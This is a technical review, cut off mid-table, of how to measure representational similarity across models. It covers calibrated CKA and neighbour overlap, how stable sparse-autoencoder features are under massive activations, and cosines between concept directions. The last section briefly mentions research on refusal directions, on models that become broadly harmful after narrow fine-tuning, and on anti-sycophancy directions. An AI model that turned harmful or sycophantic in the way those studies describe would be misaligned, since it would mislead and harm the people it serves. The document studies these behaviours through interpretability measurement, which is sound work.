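A made-up example shows how this can reverse a trend. Suppose a small and a large language model are each compared with the same vision model on 1,024 inputs. The participation ratio is 400 for both the vision model and the small language model, and 700 for the large language model. For simplicity, let the threshold equal the chance level.

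| | Small language model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Threshold for CKA | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Calibrated CKA | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Threshold for overlap | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Calibrated overlap | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on a common global geometry, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

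A correlation of 0.45 remains, and the exact figures depend on which models are included. For the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centered data, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on a smaller set of models. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on the measures tested for significance, so the dispute is about whether similarity grows with capability.

The result for debiased CKA is harder to explain. Its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, although its chance level is already zero and its shuffled scores typically stay within a few thousandths of zero on 1,024 inputs. Calibration could remove the trend only if the scores already differed very little between models. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed debiased CKA's trend by at most 0.06 within four families of language models.

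### Nuisances that both models track

Shuffling breaks the pairing of inputs but leaves each model's geometry intact, so the threshold estimates how similar the models would look if their responses to the same input were unrelated. If both models respond to the same nuisance variable, such as text length, shuffling removes that agreement too. Calibration therefore treats that agreement as real similarity.

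Massive activations make this a practical problem. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has a length of about 2,970, so it adds a component of length 297 to the average of a 10-token caption and one of 74 to the average of a 40-token caption. Without clipping or scaling to unit length, the number of tokens would be the largest source of variance in the averaged vectors. Two language models with such activations would have a CKA close to 1 on captions of 10 to 40 tokens, even if the rest of their representations had nothing in common. The threshold from shuffling would be only about 0.004, because a single dominant component means a low participation ratio, so calibration would leave the score almost unchanged.

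In the earlier ten-component example, where one shared component gives a CKA of 0.92, calibration with 1,024 inputs would lower the score by less than 0.001. Anisotropy therefore weakens the calibration when one direction can produce the whole score.

Neighbour overlap can also be misleading. Suppose both models sort the 1,024 inputs into the same 14 groups, by length or topic for example, but agree on nothing within a group. Each input's neighbours are then a random ten of about 72 candidates, which gives an overlap of about 0.14. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the same 1,024 pairs.

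A vision model doesn't see the caption, so caption length can raise its agreement with a language model only if pictures with long captions also look different. Two language models both read the caption, so its length can raise their agreement directly. When Gröger and colleagues gave unrelated random networks the same random Gaussian vectors as inputs, calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But Cui and colleagues showed that the structure in real images can make even random networks look alike. Shuffling would not remove that agreement.

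One remedy is to shuffle inputs only within groups of similar length. The shuffled scores then keep the similarity that comes from length, so the threshold rises to include it. Gröger and colleagues already recommend such restricted shuffles when the inputs come in groups, because an ordinary shuffle would break up the groups and make the threshold invalid.

### Clipping and the choice of layer

The trend that calibration preserves also depends on how the vectors are preprocessed. Shi and colleagues compared 17 vision models with language models of different sizes. They subtracted the average score for shuffled data from each similarity score, then measured the rank correlation between the result and language-model size. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the correlation was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing. When they scaled the vectors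 to length 1 without clipping them first, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92.

The similarity between BLOOMZ and vision models therefore increases with BLOOMZ model size when clipping is used and decreases when it is not. Clipping limits how much a rogue dimension can contribute to the cosine. If the same limit applies to all inputs, a coordinate that always exceeds it becomes constant and no longer affects distances before scaling. Clipping would also remove the length signal from massive activations, which is one possible explanation for the reversal. There is a good case for clipping because a few coordinates otherwise determine the neighbours, but in the BLOOMZ family, the finding that neighbour overlap grows with model size depends on clipping.

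Shi and colleagues also question whether CKA's trend is lost. When the reported score is the best over all layer pairs, the pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the best real score. For example, an anisotropic middle layer may give the best score while a more isotropic layer elsewhere sets the threshold. The table shows the trend with language-model size before and after calibration of the best layer pair.

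| Family | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families. They reasonably conclude that global convergence remains an open question. But LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each layer pair before choosing the best one also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it would keep its sign. So the order of calibration and layer selection can't be the whole explanation.

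### Larger sets of inputs

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the overlap persists when there are more candidates. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle only because the set contains nothing closer. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in the language model may be a caption about the same make of car.

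They kept the 1,024 original inputs as queries and searched for their neighbours among as many as 15 million pairs. At k = 10, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while models trained on the same kind of input kept much more of their overlap. When k was set to one percent of the dataset's size, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. Among one million pairs, the trend with language-model strength also disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was one percent of the dataset.

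An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level of 0.0000007 (10 neighbours among 15 million images), not about 800 times, as Koepke and colleagues report. In the simple model of shared groups, this overlap corresponds to about 12,000 groups of 1,250 images, a finer division than "coarse" suggests. However, Koepke and colleagues note that most matches in the larger sets were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, so the true number of groups is probably much smaller.

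Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed k covers shorter distances as the dataset grows, so the fall is at least partly a change of scale. At k = 10, they found that median overlap for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. But for copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, overlap hardly changed with the size of the set. A change of scale therefore doesn't always reduce overlap, but it does when two models' representations match less closely on small differences than on large ones, which supports Koepke and colleagues' main conclusion.

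Much of the remaining agreement comes from the dominant directions. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with detailed generated captions, keeping only the largest principal components of each model's representations. The RSA correlation was 0.75 with three components, which account for 80 percent of CKA's weight, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The smaller components remained similar across models trained on the same kind of input, so they were not just noise. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent as high as agreement between vision models by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent as high by RSA.

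The trend also weakens in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they measured capability with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the most recent models did not follow the line fitted to the original models. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction.

### Agreement on links and on distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap, a local measure that ignores distances, with global measures that depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of local versus global scope from the effect of distances by adding a global measure that ignores distances. This measure is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total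 length. After calibration, the score generally rose with model capability, as neighbour overlap did, so You, Jang and colleagues conclude that models also converge on global structure.

However, the tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the study did not establish that the rate of matching changed with model size. The tree therefore adds little evidence of global convergence beyond the overlap of single nearest neighbours.

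To test agreement on distances, You and colleagues kept the same links and gave each shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances, and t sets the tolerance. As t became smaller, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both for neighbours and for the tree. But models could have very similar distances and still fail the stricter tests. At t = 0.01, which You and colleagues call moderate, a 1 percent difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37, and a 10 percent difference reduces it to 0.00007. Their strict setting for t is a hundred times smaller.

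Gröger and colleagues' own test of local distances has a similar weakness. They used a version of CKA that replaces each inner product with exp(−distance² / 2σ²), and found no alignment beyond chance at σ = 0.1. In Koepke and colleagues' data, the average cosine between an image and its nearest neighbour among 1,024 was 0.799 in DINOv2. For vectors of length 1, that is a squared distance of 0.40, which the formula converts to about 0.000000002. If Gröger and colleagues' vectors had length 1, as in the original protocol, nearly every off-diagonal entry in the table of pairwise values would be close to zero, and the table would contain almost no information about distances. Raw scores near 1 are consistent with this.

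A more informative test by Shi and colleagues checked whether an increasing curve could convert one model's distances into another's. Such a curve would exist if the two models ordered all distances the same way but stretched them differently. In the typical vision-language pair, the best curve explained only about 0.1 percent or less of the disagreement that a straight line left unexplained. So these models differ in which inputs they place further apart, not merely in scale.

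### Directions and positions after whitening

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) defend the hypothesis with a different measure in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They compared 44 models, 25 for vision and 19 for language. They reduced each to 500 principal components, whitened the result and rotated one model's vectors to fit the other's, using 10,000 matched items. They then tested the fit on 10,000 others. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' vectors for item i, the scores are

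position score = cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)

direction score = cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

The direction score measures whether the direction from "cat" to "dog", for example, is the same in both models. Shang and colleagues calculated both scores for concepts, each represented by the average of its examples, and for single images and captions.

| Models compared | Concept directions | Concept positions | Single-item directions | Single-item positions |
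|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and language | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Vision and vision | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Vision and language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

With whitening before rotation, agreement on just one of the 500 directions would add only about 0.002 to the direction score, so a single dominant direction cannot determine the result. Networks with random weights scored near zero. The score of 0.91 is therefore strong evidence that language models share many directions between concepts, although their training data overlap.

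Shang and colleagues illustrate the need for whitening with an artificial two-dimensional example. Each point combines one of eight values of one concept with one of eight values of another, and they test whether adding a separate effect for each concept reproduces the points. In one case, the points contain no information about the second concept, but the fit still explains 0.991 of the variance because nearly all of it lies along the first concept's direction. Whitening gives both directions equal variance, and the figure falls to 0.564. The first concept accounts for about 0.5 of that, and the rest is no more than such a fit would pick up from noise. The example shows how anisotropy can produce a misleading fit, but not how often this happens in real models.

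The contrast between directions and positions is much less convincing. Shang and colleagues whiten and rotate the centered vectors, then add back each model's transformed mean. The mean cancels in the difference aᵢ − aⱼ, so it affects only the position score. Without it, the two scores should be nearly equal. If matching directions have an average correlation of r, two centered positions have an expected inner product of 500r and squared lengths of about 500, so their cosine is about r. For differences between two items, the inner product and squared lengths both double, which leaves the cosine at about r. The scores could still differ somewhat if the vectors' lengths vary a lot.

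Let s be the squared length of each restored mean relative to a typical centered vector, and c the cosine between the two means. The position score then becomes approximately

(r + sc) / (1 + s)

Shang and colleagues also report a third score, the cosine between aᵢ − bᵢ and aⱼ − bⱼ, which can be used to estimate s. This score is approximately s(1 − c) / (s(1 − c) + 1 − r). For Llama3-8B and Bloomz-560M, it is 0.994, the direction score is 0.611 and the position score is 0.182. These values give estimates of about 78 for s and 0.18 for c. Each mean would then be roughly nine times as long as a typical centered vector, and the position score would be almost entirely the cosine between the two means. For this pair, the restored means can account for the whole difference between the direction and position scores.

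Restoring the means may also explain the results of the training experiments. When the image model CLIP was fine-tuned, its position score relative to the original model changed by less than 0.05, while its direction score in the deep layers fell from 1.0 to 0.72. A long mean vector that fine-tuning barely moves would produce this pattern. Scoring the positions without restoring the means would show whether any of the difference between the two scores remains.

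In their results, the agreement also extends beyond the largest components. For captions in two language models, the direction score was 0.84 with 100 components and 0.73 with 500. If the score is roughly an average over components, the additional 400 average about 0.70. The same calculation gives about 0.31 between vision and language models. This agreement is weak, but it suggests that vision and language models share more than the three components that dominate CKA.

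The table lists how the main results depend on the measure and the preprocessing.

| Measure | Preprocessing and calibration | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, 1,024 pairs | Clipping, unit length, best layer pair | Rises with language-model capability | Huh and colleagues |
| Neighbour overlap, 1,024 pairs | Same, calibrated | Trend remains, 0.85 to 0.84 | Gröger and colleagues |
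| Linear CKA | Same, calibrated | Trend weakens, 0.86 to 0.45 | Gröger and colleagues |
| Linear CKA at a fixed layer | Clipping, unit length, calibrated | Trend keeps its sign in four families | Shi and colleagues |
| CKA and neighbour overlap, BLOOMZ middle layers | Unit length without clipping, average shuffled score subtracted | Both trends reverse | Shi and colleagues |
| Neighbour overlap, 15 million pairs | Clipping, unit length, k = 10 | Falls from 0.135 to 0.008 | Koepke and colleagues |
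| Neighbour overlap, up to 15 million pairs | Same, k at one percent of the dataset | Stable | Koepke and colleagues |
| Spanning-tree overlap | Best layer pair, calibrated | Generally rises with capability, but mostly repeats nearest neighbours | You and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
| Overlap weighted by distance | Same, with strict tolerance | Agreement weakens and trend flattens | You and colleagues |
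| Concept directions | 500 components, whitening, rotation | 0.91 between language models | Shang and colleagues |
| Concept positions | Same, with each model's mean restored | 0.36 between language models, probably lowered by the means | Shang and colleagues |

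## Matching learned features across training runs and models

Whole-model scores reduce a comparison to one number, so researchers who want more detail split the representations into learned features and check which ones recur in another training run or model. Dominant directions distort this comparison too. They can make the most important features appear to differ between two runs on the same model.

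### How sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each representation x from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes one activation per feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to these activations:

z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − b) + c))

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest activations. Training adjusts the encoder weights W, the offsets b and c, and the unit-length decoder directions dⱼ to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Ideally, each feature then responds to something a person can name, such as adverbs of frequency.

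The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers match them by direction. A common rule counts a feature as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other SAE. By chance, the best match among 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.13. The rule makes sense only when both SAEs use the same coordinates, as two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model do.

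### Two runs on the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Under their stricter rule, a feature counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. For a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent of them. For Pythia-160M, two smaller SAEs shared 42 percent.

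Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in a given SAE matched none in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so a single run misses some meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

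Unmatched features can still reflect structure that the runs share. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features that almost never recurred lay in a subspace that did recur. The runs learned different directions within that subspace. Disabling randomly chosen stable features damaged reconstruction and prediction much more than disabling four times as many unstable ones, so we would expect a model's most important features to be among the most reproducible.

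### The most important features

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in seven of ten models, the most important SAE features were less likely than random ones to have a match in another training run. They trained several SAEs on a middle layer of each model, with four times as many features as coordinates and up to 64 active features per token. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set that feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

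The table gives the results for nine of the models. The last column shows the results when Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training the SAEs.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
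| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

### How each run rebuilds PC1

PC1 dominates these layers because of massive activations, and an SAE can rebuild a single dominant direction in many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1, and suppose that a token's vector is a × v, where a is a large number. One run might learn a single feature that points along v. Another might learn two features,

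d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

where u is perpendicular to v. If both have an activation of a, the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly a × v. A third run might do the same with a different perpendicular direction, w. All three reconstructions are perfect, but the features of the second and third runs have a cosine of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so it favours none of these solutions.

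The example also shows why such features seem important. Setting d₁ to zero leaves 0.5a × v − 0.87a × u. The squared error is a², the same as if PC1 were missing altogether, and three-quarters of it lies along u, where the original vector had no component. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that was perpendicular to PC1. In four models, this alone produced 88 to 100 percent of the average increase in loss. A high importance score can therefore result from disrupting a cancellation inside the SAE rather than from removing a concept the model uses.

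Each model had 38 to 106 features that partly overlapped with PC1 in this way, about 1 percent of the features in use. At most 2.6 percent of them recurred in another run. Features with almost no PC1 component recurred at the usual rate, and the few that pointed nearly along PC1 recurred every time.

### Why variance explained hides errors

PC1 also inflates the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy, the share of variance it explains. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the total variance. The squared error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, which Delisle and Tan call content error. With each error expressed as the fraction of variance missed in its own part,

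total error = w₁ × (PC1 error) + (1 − w₁) × (content error)

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

content error ≈ total error / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.89 percent of the total variance (w₁ = 0.99888), so an SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would explain that much. The SAE explains 99.96 percent of the total variance but misses 33 percent of the variance outside PC1. Because so little variance lies outside PC1, this content error is about 890 times the total error.

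Comparisons between models can be even more misleading. The total error is 6.7 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 0.037 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, so Qwen's SAE looks about 180 times as accurate. Outside PC1, however, the error is 33 percent for Qwen's SAE and 22 percent for Gemma's.

This matters more for some published SAEs than for others. The content error was typically about twice the total error in Gemma Scope 2, but only 2 to 5 percent higher than the total error in the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. Preprocessing explains part of the difference. For one OpenAI SAE, the content error was 1.03 times the total error on the normalized activations it was trained on and 10.9 times the total error on the original activations.

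### Removing PC1 before training

To correct both problems, Delisle and Tan subtract each centered vector's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output. The language model still receives PC1, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct it. In the seven affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

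Content error also fell in all nine models measured, by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the others. This is probably because a standard SAE uses nearly all of its active features on PC1 at tokens with massive activations. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features at such tokens overlapped with PC1. The corrected SAE has one extra number per token, the PC1 component. When the researchers reduced its active features to 63 to compensate, it kept 68 to 99 percent of the improvement in the four models tested.

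Delisle and Tan also made the ranking more reproducible without retraining, by excluding every feature in the original SAEs whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01. The 50 most important remaining features recurred 77.5 to 96 percent of the time. This excluded at most 4 percent of the features, too few to raise the average sharing rate by much, so the features at the top of the original ranking were unusually unstable.

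Leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking also made the top features more useful for changing a model's behaviour. In one test, the researchers edited five of the top 50 features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the new ranking, it worked 9, 32 and 4 percent of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 65 percent with either ranking.

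### Magnitude penalties and whitening

A penalty on large activations also restores agreement. In the example, the total activation is 2a for the two-feature solution and a for the single feature, so penalizing the total makes the single feature the better solution. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised top-50 sharing from 6.4 to 94.9 percent and changed the number of active features and the content error by less than 1 percent.

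However, the number of features that partly overlapped with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, whereas the two-feature example suggests there would be only one. The share of these features that recurred rose from 3 to 72 percent. The penalty evidently made the solution more reproducible, but the example doesn't fully explain how. SAEs that use ReLU with a magnitude penalty instead of TopK had top-50 sharing of 95 to 100 percent in all eight models tested, which is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that such SAEs are more stable.

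Whitening is another way to stop PC1 from dominating the training objective. Delisle and Tan tested it on Qwen-2.5-7B with a small amount of shrinkage. When both methods used 64 numbers per token, whitening reduced content error by 39.4 percent, compared with 37.6 percent for removing PC1. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value, because it no longer gave PC1 extra weight. In Gemma-2-2B, whitening slightly increased content error. These tests measured reconstruction, so they don't show whether whitening makes the top features more reproducible.

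### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two or more sets of activations. Researchers use crosscoders to look for differences between models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version. If the most prominent features change with the random seed, some apparent differences may come from the crosscoder rather than the models.

Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. The pairs were two identical copies, two copies with the first principal component (PC1) doubled in the second, two different layers, and an earlier training checkpoint with the final model. Only 3 to 4 percent of the top 50 features recurred across seeds. Removing PC1 from both inputs raised this to between 83 and 93 percent, while removing a random direction did not produce a similar increase. The checkpoint pair comes closest to comparing two models,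 but both checkpoints come from the same training run, so the experiment doesn't show that separately trained models share features.

### Limits of the correction

Removing PC1 hardly increases the share of all dictionary features that recur. That share was between 44 and 68 percent with or without the correction, though it rose from 47.8 to 61.4 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and fell slightly in GPT-2. The correction mainly changes which features look important, and much of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose described remains.

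The problem also depends on the model and layer. In the two Gemma-2 models, the top features were already highly reproducible. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11 percent of the variance, and 96 percent of the top 50 features recurred without correction.

Top-50 sharing also depends on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's nonzero activations with other nonzero values of the same feature instead of zero, top-50 sharing without the correction was 83 percent in GPT-2 but only 27.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B. Ignoring the loss at the first position also raised top-50 sharing in GPT-2, from 5.5 to 70 percent.

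This sensitivity might explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mattered little in GPT-2. Excluding the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance in that model from 97 to 4 percent, leaving no dominant direction for the SAE to reconstruct. The two studies also addressed different questions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared random samples of stable and unstable features, while the instability that Delisle and Tan found is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Like Gerasimov and colleagues, Delisle and Tan found that across all features, the more important ones were slightly more reproducible.

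In the image model DINOv2, removing PC1 lowered overall sharing from 28.8 to 16.6 percent. A shared dominant direction can create matches as well as prevent them. If two features each have a squared cosine of 0.7 with PC1, with the same sign, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.7, just enough to count as shared. Some of the original matches may have arisen this way.

### Agreement between different models

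Comparing two models' features requires a baseline from repeated SAE runs on each model. If two runs on the same model share only half their features, finding that two models also share half is not evidence that the models differ. Comparing only the most important features would be worse, because in GPT-2 even two runs on the same model would seem to share almost none.

Models with different coordinates need a different matching rule, usually the correlation between two features' activations on the same text. Massive activations can inflate this correlation. Suppose a feature in each model has an activation of 1,000 at the first token of every 128-token text and around 1 elsewhere. The two features then have a correlation above 0.999, whatever they respond to in the rest of the text.

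*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds. In the intermediate layers, at least 99 percent of SAE features had a match in another copy with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. But in most internal layers, when McCann applied one copy's SAE to another copy's activations, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the mean. Rotating the second copy's activations to fit the first copy's raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann concluded that the copies learn the same features in randomly rotated coordinates, and that matching decoders don't guarantee that an SAE will work on another model.

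The failure to transfer is convincing, but the high decoder cosines are hard to reconcile with random rotations. If one model's features were a randomly rotated version of the other's, their best cosines before rotation should be about 0.16 for a dictionary of this size, not above 0.9. The cosines may be high because the SAEs started from the same random weights and many decoder directions barely moved during training. McCann doesn't report whether they did. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from the same seed. Repeating the comparison with different SAE seeds would show whether this is the cause.

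Good reconstruction after rotation is also weak evidence of shared features. In a smaller model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, the SAE explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, compared with 98 to 99 percent for the rotated activations of another copy. Aligning the main directions of variance could therefore be enough to produce most of the good reconstruction. Comparing the activations of individual features is a better test. In Pythia-70M, their average correlation between copies rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, which suggests that the features partly match.

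Rotation alone cannot align models of different widths. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) instead uses learned linear maps with an offset. McCann reports that SAEs transferred from small models with these maps reduce the compute needed to train SAEs for larger models.

The broadest evidence on different model families comes from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trained one shared dictionary of features for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. During training, the method normalizes the models' feature activations before choosing a common set of active features, so that the model with the largest values doesn't dominate the choice.

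The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much variance as separate SAEs. When active features were selected independently for each model, a typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.785 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs matched after training. For a given piece of text, an average of 59 of the 128 features were selected in all four models.

Part of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the SAE for reconstructing one model's activations from another's features. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a model they had left out. That model's features agreed with the others' just as well. This shows that a model outside the original set can use the same dictionary, but not that an independent SAE would find the same features, because the new encoder was still trained to reproduce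 which features were active for the original models.

Features were also more consistent between models in what activates them than in how they affect the output. Scores for how clearly a description predicted a feature's activations correlated at about 0.9 between models, while scores for the feature's effect on the output correlated at 0.48. The same feature can therefore respond to similar text in two models but affect their predictions differently.

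## Alignment evaluations that compare concept directions

To study one concept, such as refusal or honesty, researchers usually compute a single direction rather than a whole dictionary of features. The direction is a difference of means, the average activation on prompts that involve the concept minus the average on prompts that don't. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, traces this method to Marks and Tegmark (2023). Researchers can then steer a model by adding the direction to its activations, or ablate the direction by removing each activation's component along it.

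Many safety claims rest on cosines between concept directions. For example, a high cosine between the refusal directions for two languages counts as evidence that the same mechanism causes refusal in both. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined models that became broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani et al., 2026) compared directions computed from text with directions computed from images.

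| Study | Directions compared | Cosine | Chance level given | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | Eleven kinds of refusal, Gemma-2-9B | Typically 0.4 to 0.6 | None in the main text | Difference of means only |
| Li and colleagues | Misalignment after different training data, Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B | 0.77 to 0.80 for similar data formats, −0.12 to 0.46 for different ones | None in the main text | Difference of means only |
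| Nadaf | Activation shifts in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 (a sharing index) | 0.11 | Common component removed |
| Zeng and colleagues | Text and image versions of eight concepts, UniAR | −0.02 to 0.60 | 0.016 | Difference of means only |

The same cosine can be remarkable in one model and ordinary in another, depending on how unrelated directions score there.

### What a difference of means cancels and keeps

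When a concept direction is the difference between two mean activations, an offset shared by all activations cancels in the subtraction. Centering the activations first therefore doesn't change the direction. Random pairs of a model's activations can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even when its differences of means point in all directions.

High-variance directions don't cancel when one group's mean activation is subtracted from the other's. If the two groups of prompts differ in length, topic or punctuation, the difference of means includes that contrast too. Even if the groups are perfectly balanced, their means differ by chance, and they differ most along the directions in which activations vary most. The negation directions in Gemma-3-4B show this kind of effect. Their cosine across languages was 0.96 because one coordinate held most of their squared length.

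Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a topic confound by drawing about 90 percent of the examples from one topic. They computed directions for ten concepts, each relative to the average of all the concepts' means. The directions then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and their steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. If two concepts shared only this topic, their directions would have a cosine of about 0.849², or 0.72.

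Xenos and colleagues corrected this by projecting each direction onto a subspace in which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. The cosine with the topic fell to 0.071 and the steering score recovered to 0.543, although the method never used the topic labels.

### The chance level for unrelated directions

Suppose we compute two independent differences of means in 4,096 dimensions, each between random groups of unrelated prompts. If variance is the same in every direction, the root-mean-square cosine between them is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016.

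Now let one direction hold half of the variance. Scale the vectors so that the other 4,095 directions have a total variance of 1, and let a and b be the two differences' components along the dominant direction. Both are draws from a standard normal distribution. The remaining parts of the two vectors have lengths very close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular, so

cosine ≈ ab / √((a² + 1)(b² + 1))

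The root-mean-square cosine equals the average of a²/(a² + 1), which is about 0.34. Roughly one unrelated pair in six has a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5. If the dominant direction holds 10 percent of the variance, the typical cosine is about 0.09, and at 90 percent it is about 0.67. One over the square root of the participation ratio gives a quick estimate, but it is too high when one direction dominates (0.5 instead of 0.34), because a large component along that direction also lengthens the vector.

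In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the cosine similarities that arise by chance between directions in Qwen3-14B, whose activations have 5,120 coordinates. They computed an anti-sycophancy direction from 128 pairs of activations and compared it with 320 random directions of each of three kinds.

| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
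|---|---|---|
| Any direction in the space | 0.014 | 0% |
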